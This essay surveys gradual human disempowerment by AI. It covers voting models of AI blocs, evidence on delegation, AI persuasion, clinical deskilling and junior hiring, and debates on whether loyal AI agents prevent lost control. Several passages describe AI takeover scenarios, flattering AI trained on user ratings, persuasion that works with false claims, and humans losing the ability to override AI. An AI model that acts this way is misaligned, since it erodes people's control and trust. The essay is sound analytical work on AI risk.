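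- An organisation removes people from its decisions.
- AI systems become deciders themselves.
- AI systems choose the options that people get to see.

Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority, and each member independently votes yes or no with even odds. A member's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of the 256 equally likely combinations of their votes, or 27.3% of the time.

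If four of the seats instead go to AI systems that always vote together, a human member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four humans all vote against the AI block, which has a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. The block's vote changes the outcome unless all five humans agree, which gives it a probability of 93.75%. The block holds 44% of the seats but has 15 times the influence of any one person. The table shows the same committee with different numbers of AI seats.

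| AI seats (voting together) | Each human is decisive | The AI block is decisive | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% | – | 126 | 126 |
| 1 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 126 | 56 |
| 2 | 23.4% | 54.7% | 56 | 21 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 78.1% | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

With four AI seats, the humans can still take the seats back if they all agree. With five they can't, because any vote to remove the AI systems needs the AI systems' support. Moon and Boudreaux call such an end point a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. (A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition.)

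Hardly any city will give an AI a council seat, but four councillors who follow the same assistant's advice have the same effect as four AI seats, without any change to the rules. The percentages assume that the other councillors vote at even odds, and real people would sometimes unite against bad advice. Still, if each of the five others had an independent 80% chance of opposing the block, all five would do so only 33% of the time, and the block would win the other 67%. A disciplined party of four would be just as powerful, but voters can remove a party, whereas these councillors may not even know that they form a block.

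If the city cuts the committee from nine people to three, each remaining member's vote decides the outcome 50% of the time. These three may feel more powerful than before, but the other six have lost their say.

Control over the options wouldn't show up in the table. Suppose all nine members are human and are considering three plans for a street: a fee, an exemption for residents, and closure. Three members rank the plans in that order. Three rank the exemption first, closure second and the fee last, and the other three rank closure first, the fee second and the exemption last. If an assistant leaves out closure, the fee wins. If it leaves out the fee, the exemption wins, and if it leaves out the exemption, the street closes. Everyone votes freely, and the result is six votes to three each time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle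 of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw.

To apply the model, someone has to identify who makes the decisions, which is fairly easy for a committee and much harder for a market or a culture. The model describes how power could shift but doesn't show whether it will.

### Small harms and a final trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another gradual danger, in which things visibly go wrong. She contrasts the "decisive" view, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this accumulation to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

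Her account borrows from systems analysis, which studies how parts of a larger whole affect each other. A small fault spreads along the connections between systems. It grows as other systems build on the error, or as its effects return to the system where it began. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. For instance, more surveillance might lead citizens to resist, which might prompt the government to watch them even more closely.

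She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. The figures are part of a thought experiment, not a forecast.

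This would be easier for a government to notice than gradual disempowerment. People notice a power cut, so officials have many chances to make repairs before the end, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the power stays on and services improve. The two could also end differently, because a collapse that destroyed the automated systems would make people's work valuable again, if enough people survived with the skills to do it. Investing in backup systems would help against collapse but might do nothing for a council that approves whatever the software proposes.

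### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of both accounts. He thinks they describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the trend. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. The people who lose work to AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

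Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. So he doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A warning about disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it, and fear of powerful AI could change politics before such AI exists. He calls a large break of this kind a "social singularity".

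The prospect of resistance is a good objection to any claim that the process will be smooth, but it is weaker evidence about who would win. The Luddites had little lasting success, and the British government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won contractual limits on AI, but they did so while the studios still needed writers. Both cases fit the view that resistance works best while people can withhold something others need.

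Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They discuss revolt as a last resort and suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop it, although Jedlička is right that they treat the subject briefly. Duvenaud puts more weight on conflict in the interview with Wiblin. He thinks that if 30 or 40% of people were jobless and had plenty of time to protest, a government would collapse unless it restricted their freedom. In his view, the government would also no longer need them to move around freely and get to work. On this account, strong opposition could lead to the loss of political rights.

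One reply to the point about different countries is that those that hold back would fall behind their competitors. If only some countries gave up the economic gains of AI to protect people's influence, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least. But countries with very different labour laws and welfare systems have traded with each other for decades without all adopting the harshest ones, so a large, rich bloc might hold out for a long time. How long depends on how big an advantage countries gain by replacing people with AI, which nobody knows yet.

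### Why couldn't people take it back?

Jedlička's objections concern how people might become disempowered. Whether they would later regain influence is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two quantities to distinguish these issues. The first, from 0 to 1, describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. The second, Q, is the probability that they keep or regain meaningful influence in a given scenario, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. For example, the people of occupied Denmark had little influence in 1943 but recovered it two years later. To show that gradual disempowerment would be a permanent catastrophe, one has to show that Q is low, not just that influence would decline.

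Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why people might be unable to recover:

1. The AI systems would be in control and would have to decide to hand power back.
2. People might have lost the skills to take over.
3. AI would be part of so many decisions that removing it would be slow and costly.

The first reason involves something close to a takeover. If the systems do what their operators ask, they should hand power back on request, unless the operators refuse. The other two reasons fit gradual disempowerment better, but they show only that recovery would be hard, not impossible. The road-pricing city could train new staff and put up with bad traffic for a few years while they learned, but it would have to want this badly enough, and other cities would have to let it fall behind for a while.

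Duvenaud imagines a family that lives comfortably on an acre of land until others in the economy begin to regard this as "criminally decadent", since the same energy could run millions of artificial minds. The family's property rights might then no longer protect them. But he says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share of a huge economy forever. In the same interview, he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, so the lack of such a story doesn't contradict it, but without one it is hard to say how much of the estimated risk comes from gradual disempowerment.

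At least two things could fill the gap. The first is a failed uprising, which Jedlička himself notes can strengthen the existing order for decades or even settle a society's path permanently. If people revolt after the state has stopped needing them, and lose, the government may make sure they never get another chance. The second is a sudden loss of control. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people get some way into gradual disempowerment and then AI systems turn out to be misaligned, or take over quickly. By then, the officials who should have noticed might have spent years approving whatever the systems proposed.

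## Has human decision-making begun to erode?

Officials who approve everything an AI system proposes may have lost their influence, or they may simply be getting good proposals. Four developments look much alike from outside, and people often run them together. In the road-pricing city they would look like this:

1. Use: the council reads the pricing model's forecast before it sets the fee.
2. Delegation: the model sets the fee, and the council reviews it once a year.
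3. Loss of skill: nobody on the staff can calculate a fee without the model.
4. Loss of the power to reverse: the council votes to set the fee itself again, fails, and goes back to the model.

Only the last is disempowerment in the full sense. A council that has delegated setting the fee can take the task back while someone still knows how to calculate it, and a council that has lost the skill may be able to hire someone who has it. People don't need to recover every lost skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of navigating by the stars, which people with GPS can forget without losing any power over where they go.

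The evidence is weaker for items further down the list. AI use is easy to establish. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI. An April 2026 MIT report, summarised in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, covered more than 20 companies. Workers there spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but the skills they needed did not change consistently.

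### What people hand over to a chatbot

The study by Sharma and colleagues is the largest on delegation. They used Claude models to sort 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for three things: conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, users handing over moral judgements, and users handing over decisions that depended on their own values. Severe forms of each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

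In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic interest and got the exact words, the emojis and an instruction to wait three to four hours before sending. They sent the message more or less unchanged and came back for the next one. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a user's values are seldom clear from a transcript. They found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings might encourage such conversations.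 These conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

The findings warrant caution in both directions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. A bigger limitation is that the data come from consumer chats, where somebody who lets Claude write a message can still write the next one herself. These chats provide little evidence about delegation in firms and ministries, where it matters most for gradual disempowerment.

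In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That is a lot of delegation in six months, but people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The percentage also doesn't show how often the supervisors disagree with Claude, or what happens when they do.

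### Can people still make up their own minds?

Even people who delegate nothing to AI can lose influence if it is better than other people at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again.

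AI moved people's ratings about 14 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Those debaters moved ratings 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

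The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and needed a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People hardly noticed the difference, which suggests they may not catch an AI's errors by intuition.

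AI also changed what people did with their money, which is harder than changing a rating. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

The effects faded, though. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. So a single conversation doesn't seem to change anyone's politics permanently. But an election campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day, and nobody knows what weekly conversations would do.

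These experiments show what AI can do when somebody instructs it to persuade paid volunteers who stay for 14 minutes. They don't show that it has already changed a public decision. The participants also still make their own decisions and can change their minds again. In the meantime, those who run the AI or choose what it argues for gain influence, so some of the effect would be a transfer of power between people.

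### Do doctors get worse without their AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

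This is a worrying drop in a measure that matters to patients. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study only compared two periods. Differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that did not find the same thing. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

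| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

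The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies and may have come to expect its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But their less experienced doctors were on average about two years into the trial by the last phase and would normally have improved in that time, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

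In both studies, the doctor still steers the instrument and looks at the screen, so she gets some practice even with the software on. The council's staff would get none if the model set every fee. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, worries that people in that situation would lose the skills they no longer practise and then have to rely on the systems to repair themselves.

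### Fewer first jobs

A profession can also lose a skill because too few young people learn it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees through the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do. They then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

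Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

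In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when everybody works from home, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI could do. They used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI was often indistinguishable from zero.

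The timing gives them some support. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In a working paper, the economist Joshua Mask also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

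Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a decent reply. In their data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks only from 18 to 15 points when they account for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. The decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work wouldn't explain. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Lambert and Schindler's data, which came from online CVs and job advertisements.

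They acknowledge other weaknesses in their result. Accounting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees cuts the 18 points to 9, though this may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. A national survey also shows a gap of only 2 points up to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and its estimate is consistent with no gap. AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody can yet say whether it explains most of it or very little.

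Even if AI caused the entire decline in entry-level jobs, that wouldn't show that human decision-making has eroded, because junior workers make few decisions. The decline matters for human influence because it may leave fewer people with the experience to check AI's work later. Accountants, for example, need junior jobs now to be experienced by 2040. Lambert and Schindler share this concern, though they expect better management of remote staff to solve much of the problem if they are right about its cause.

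### What would count as lost influence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in corporate decisions, culture, lawmaking and the courts, according to EconoTimes. These measures would mostly show how much people use AI and delegate to it. They could rise substantially while people were still able to take back everything they had delegated, and Kulveit and colleagues don't specify what level should cause concern.

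Boudreaux, who modelled how committees can lose their say to AI, told RAND that he would watch trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Override rates come closer to the question, but they mean little unless somebody also knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the pricing model makes 1,000 recommendations a year:

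| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Year 8, if the model has improved | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Year 8, if the staff have stopped checking | 50 | 12 | 8 | 42 |

The override rate falls from 6% to 1.2% whether the council has a better model or has stopped governing the streets. A falling rate is therefore evidence of lost influence only if the model's error rate has stayed the same, which somebody who doesn't depend on the model has to establish. Even then, the figures would not include any option the model never proposed.

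Time per decision has a similar weakness. An official may decide faster because software has organized the file. But if the file takes four minutes to read and she approves it in nine seconds, she hasn't read it. Mitchell and two co-authors warn that repeated requests for approval can wear down people's attention, EconoTimes reports. MIT found that more workers are moving into supervision, so it would be worth knowing whether they read what they approve.

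The most direct evidence that human decision-making has eroded would be failed attempts to take decisions back from AI. A firm might try to return a task to its staff and give up because they can no longer do it, or a ministry might overrule its software and reverse itself within a month. A few failures would prove little, since organisations also fail at ordinary reforms, but a rising share of failed attempts, in tasks that people used to manage without help, would be hard to explain away.

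None of the studies of chats, persuasion, doctors or jobs measures how often people at work override an AI whose error rate is known, or whether they spend less time on each decision than they used to. Boudreaux describes his indicators as trends he and his co-author want to measure. Some employers may have these figures, since software usually logs who approved what and when. Nobody seems to keep a public count of failed attempts to take decisions back from AI, and such a count would leave out organisations that never try.

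The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether reliance on software can be reversed. The researchers took the software away, and the doctors found about as many growths as before. The council could likewise stop using its pricing model for a month to learn how many fees the staff can still set, how long they need and how much worse the traffic gets. If it doesn't dare to try, the decision has probably already become hard to take back.

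## Would giving everyone a loyal AI agent prevent gradual disempowerment?

The road-pricing council might not have got into that position if everyone involved had had a loyal AI agent. A resident's personal agent, of the kind Krier proposes, would have told her that the fee on her street no longer made sense. A councillor's agent would have told him that nobody on the staff could calculate a fee any more, and how much it would cost to train someone. If such agents were loyal and competent, people might keep their influence no matter how much they delegated.

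Which danger should take priority depends on whether loyal AI agents would prevent gradual disempowerment. If they would, alignment work would remove most of the gradual danger along with the sudden one. If not, a country could solve the technical problem of alignment and still end up with a council that only approves what it is given. Kulveit and colleagues expect the latter, but several people who share their other worries about AI have disagreed with them at length online.

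### Two ways to lose, according to Davidson

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, Tom Davidson claims that every convincing version of the scenario requires either misaligned AI or an outcome in which a few people hold power over everyone else. He grants that all people could coherently lose their influence even if the technical alignment problem is solved, but he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

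A co-author of the paper objected that this standard is too high, because a risk can be worth working on without being as likely as a coup. Davidson agreed and qualified his wording. Even if his claim is right, most people could still lose power. He accepts that states may lose interest in citizens whose work they don't need, and that markets could strip nearly everyone of power without anybody planning it, but he denies that the owners and leaders at the top would lose theirs too.

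Davidson also thinks people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge. A takeover or a coup has somebody powerful pushing for it, and by the time it is visible, it may be too late to stop. As a gradual loss unfolded, people would come to understand it far better than they do now, and could use AI to help. This repeats the premise about implementation problems and again assumes that people can see the failure, which a falling override rate alone wouldn't reveal.

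Davidson also argues that AI probably wouldn't stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would work on alignment for years while gradual disempowerment played out. If they were roughly on people's side, they would improve the next generation, which would do the work better still. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be a sudden loss of control. He grants that an intermediate degree of misalignment could last, for instance if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable.

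### Would people still own the economy?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence when they lose their wages. Davidson answers that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people, and their AI systems could invest for them as well as any machine invests for itself. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would compete with cheap copies of themselves until their pay barely covered their running costs. If they earned 600 a year in total and paid 580 for computing power, the 580 would go to the owners of the data centres, leaving the AI systems 20 to spend. If they kept more, the state could tax it.

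One commenter doubted that competition would be so thorough, since some companies grow enormous despite facing competition. A small surplus could matter if AI systems save more than people do. Suppose AI systems start with 2% of all wealth, earn 10% a year and reinvest everything, while people also earn 10% but spend half of those earnings. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 84 years. If people also reinvested everything, their share wouldn't shrink.

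People also need access to profitable investments. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI adviser was. Another commenter on Davidson's post replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much. The rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, so this objection is again about power becoming concentrated among some people.

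The objection that people would depend on the state is harder to answer. Kulveit argued that the state becomes more important to people when they live on property and tax revenue, because it has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asked how this would differ from today, since property already depends on the state. The reply was that workers who lose their savings today can still earn a wage. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

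Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income without the government having to decide each year to redistribute. That would help if the government neglected its citizens, but less if it became hostile to them, because a legislature that can forbid people to spend their capital can also take it away.

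### Who decides what people want?

AI systems may soon produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson thinks people would still control culture as long as they are the ones paying for it. Some would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as some do now, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who flourished.

Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was political discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence the American right. In his view, the people behind them affect what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that, unlike in the Twitter example, people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners may not care how the content affects anyone. Shareholders of a company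 that fills social media with clickbait will probably be satisfied as long as it makes money.

A commenter gave a more hopeful reason. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, whose writing was hostile to it, because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. If AI makes it easy to write wittily, a side with 1% of the resources might produce content about as engaging as a side with 99%, and people could choose whichever they preferred. This works only if there is a limit to how much attention content can win, and both sides can reach it. But AI beat the champion debaters mostly by writing more, which favours the side that has the resources to send more messages, although a person can read only so much in a day.

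### Kings who kept their titles

Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has hardly any say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit used this example to ask why we should expect formal power to keep bringing real power. A president or chief executive might likewise hold every legal right over an AI-run institution but have hardly any say in what it does.

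A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament, the people rebelled, and he was executed. James II also defied Parliament and was overthrown. The American colonies fought a war over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully only after all this. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force while the others surrender, which is much closer to a sudden loss of control.

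The objection is right about how kings lost power, and it weakens the analogy as evidence that power can be lost without a fight. The analogy still shows that a title can outlast the power behind it. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. The right to refuse still exists on paper, but using it would cause a crisis. Similarly, the council in the eighth year can legally overrule the pricing model but never does. The councillors hold back because overruling it would make traffic worse. That is a much weaker deterrent than an army, so they could presumably take their power back if they wanted it enough.

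The change was also partly peaceful. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give up power. The commenter who described this thought AI could persuade people in the same way. He hoped, but wasn't certain, that open debate would persuade them only if giving up power really was right.

### Whom does a government's AI serve?

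Suppose the city with road pricing buys an AI system to run its administration, and the mayor orders the system to waive the fee for her brother's taxi firm.

An AI system loyal to a mayor would obey orders that a human clerk might refuse or report to a journalist. Kulveit thinks that aligning a government's AI to a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and the citizens would fight this. If they lost, the AI's loyalty would have helped bring about one of the outcomes Davidson already fears.

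If the system serves the institution, it refuses, which sounds much better. But it will also refuse the mayor when she wants to abolish the fee because residents hate it, if the administration needs the revenue. Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI to themselves in this way, until the people in charge only rubber-stamp its decisions. He doubts that a few dozen people really control a large state or company even now, because the person nominally in charge often serves it more than they direct it. Davidson asks why officeholders wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. A city charter does state that the city exists for its residents, but it rarely specifies how much revenue to give up for them, so the system would have to get that figure from another source.

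If the city's AI system serves the citizens, it has to decide between residents who want quiet and passengers who want a quick ride home. Davidson thinks many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. How much this helps depends on what those agents are allowed to do. Citizens still govern if their agents can cast binding votes, but if the agents can only send comments, the city's own system decides which of the many comments matter.

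An AI can be loyal in all three cases, but its loyalty protects the residents only in the last, and only if they also have a vote.

### Would a wise adviser warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another online discussion of the paper that people would ask their AIs for advice. A capable AI aligned to its user would warn her if she was about to lose her power, and she would try to prevent it out of self-interest. Shareholders would vote against arrangements that made their shares worthless, and board members against arrangements that made the board irrelevant, without needing to coordinate with anyone. Greenblatt doesn't think the AI has to be a perfect adviser, as long as it doesn't deliberately give bad advice.

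One sceptical reply joked about an adviser that confirms the problem and says only a massive reform of the government would fix it. The adviser then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's own systems are watching, and offers mental health tips instead. The difficulty behind the joke is real. Krier's agents would have to stay within the law, and a state that has stopped serving its citizens would still decide what their agents may help them with.

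Another objection is that an organisation that waits hours for its people to consider the AI's advice may lose to one whose AI simulates the whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that people needn't make the decisions themselves. If the AI is really on their side, letting it decide could serve them better than asking for its advice, and they would only have to ask now and then whether they are still in control.

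People also have to listen to their AI agents. Political leaders today often appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, as a commenter on Davidson's post pointed out. Davidson tried to construct a scenario in which everyone loses even though alignment is solved, and it starts from the same weakness. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell that. Truthful AI also makes its developers look bad, so they offer less of it, perhaps convincing themselves that the version they sell is truthful. When people need a warning, hardly anyone has a system that would give it, and when the few who do pass it on, everyone else takes it as an attack.

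Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks it unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. Employees of AI companies also have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. But the ratings Claude's users gave to potentially harmful conversations suggest that a company could weaken the warnings unintentionally by training on what users like.

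If the cause is competition between countries, a warning also has to lead to an agreement. Davidson thinks a few leaders with honest advisers should manage this, but he describes one way it could fail. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other AI's training data and code for hidden loyalties. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might report what it learns to the first country, and neither AI can be trusted to inspect the other until it has been inspected itself.

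### When owners stop checking

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that disempowerment happens by default even if every AI system does what its user and developer want. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, they have to stay in control of a world where AI is better than they are at nearly everything, and he knows of no good plan for that. In his account, people can lose control in the second phase because those who let their AI systems act alone outcompete those who supervise theirs, even if no system disobeys, misunderstands, revolts or conspires.

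Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen, who had criticised the paper, wrongly assumed that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to make their systems fully autonomous on purpose. He also has little faith in rules that require human oversight. A supervisor is unlikely to object to much if she knows that the AI makes better decisions than she does and that her employer will replace her if she slows it down.

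However, an owner can stop supervising without giving up what she owns. Davidson says he could compete perfectly well by letting his AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight. Greenblatt likewise thinks that handing over decisions is fine, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. If the owner of a delivery firm hasn't read a contract in ten years but still receives the profits and spends them on a hospital, she has a good deal of influence over the economy, though very little over deliveries. She could find out how much influence she really has by telling the firm to stop using residential streets.

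In the discussion with Greenblatt, a defender of the paper used a simple model to explain the competitive argument. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while those in team B ask for the same on the condition that they stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in control.

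Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why B's condition should cost it much. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as hard as A's, and leave it to its people to decide what to do with the results later. He then worked out a version in which the winner does take everything and B's head start is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead:

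1. If alignment is solved, B wins almost half the time.
2. If it isn't, B spends a month on safety. It now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a chance of 2/6.
3. Suppose the month of work succeeds half the time. B's chance of winning with its people in control is then 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

B's chances fall by two-thirds, a large loss. But Greenblatt counts this as an alignment failure because it isn't gradual and B's people wanted control throughout.

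The two sides disagree about whether B loses resources once or repeatedly. A single loss of 10% leaves B with 90% of what it would have had. If staying in charge takes 10% of B's resources every year, B has about 12% left after twenty years. One of the paper's authors expects repeated losses, because safer systems may continue to perform worse or proving that a system is safe may stay expensive. Competition could then stop people from using a working solution to alignment.

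Greenblatt disputes only the claim that nobody would be left in control, so his position is compatible with a fairly bleak future. He puts the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of the world's output today, and less if AI makes the economy much larger, so the people who kept control could afford to keep everyone else alive. His critics pointed out that people want more than food, and that power might end up with one to three people. Greenblatt agreed that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

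### Could property rights for AI protect people?

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, proposes a protection that doesn't depend on loyalty. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he suggests giving AI systems the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own things once they have stable goals of their own, though he doesn't think current systems do. They would then depend on secure property themselves, he argues, and would hesitate to rob or kill people because doing so would make everyone's property less secure.

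Assadi's example is Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves. They don't, because each would wonder whether it was next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized nearly all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

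Filan objected that Alaskans produce things and that people in this future wouldn't. AI systems could agree to expropriate only those who do no useful work, and the working systems would feel safe. Assadi replied that they shouldn't feel safe, because newer systems will make them obsolete and they will then be idle owners, just like the people. None of them would therefore want a rule that allows the expropriation of owners who do no useful work.

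This depends on AI continuing to improve in a way that leaves older systems behind. If owners can upgrade old systems indefinitely, those systems face less risk of falling behind. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought that would be much harder, since engineers can inspect an AI's training data and each of its artificial neurons, but can't do that with a brain. Assadi suggested digital copies of human minds, which would be as easy to work on as an AI, if anyone can make them.

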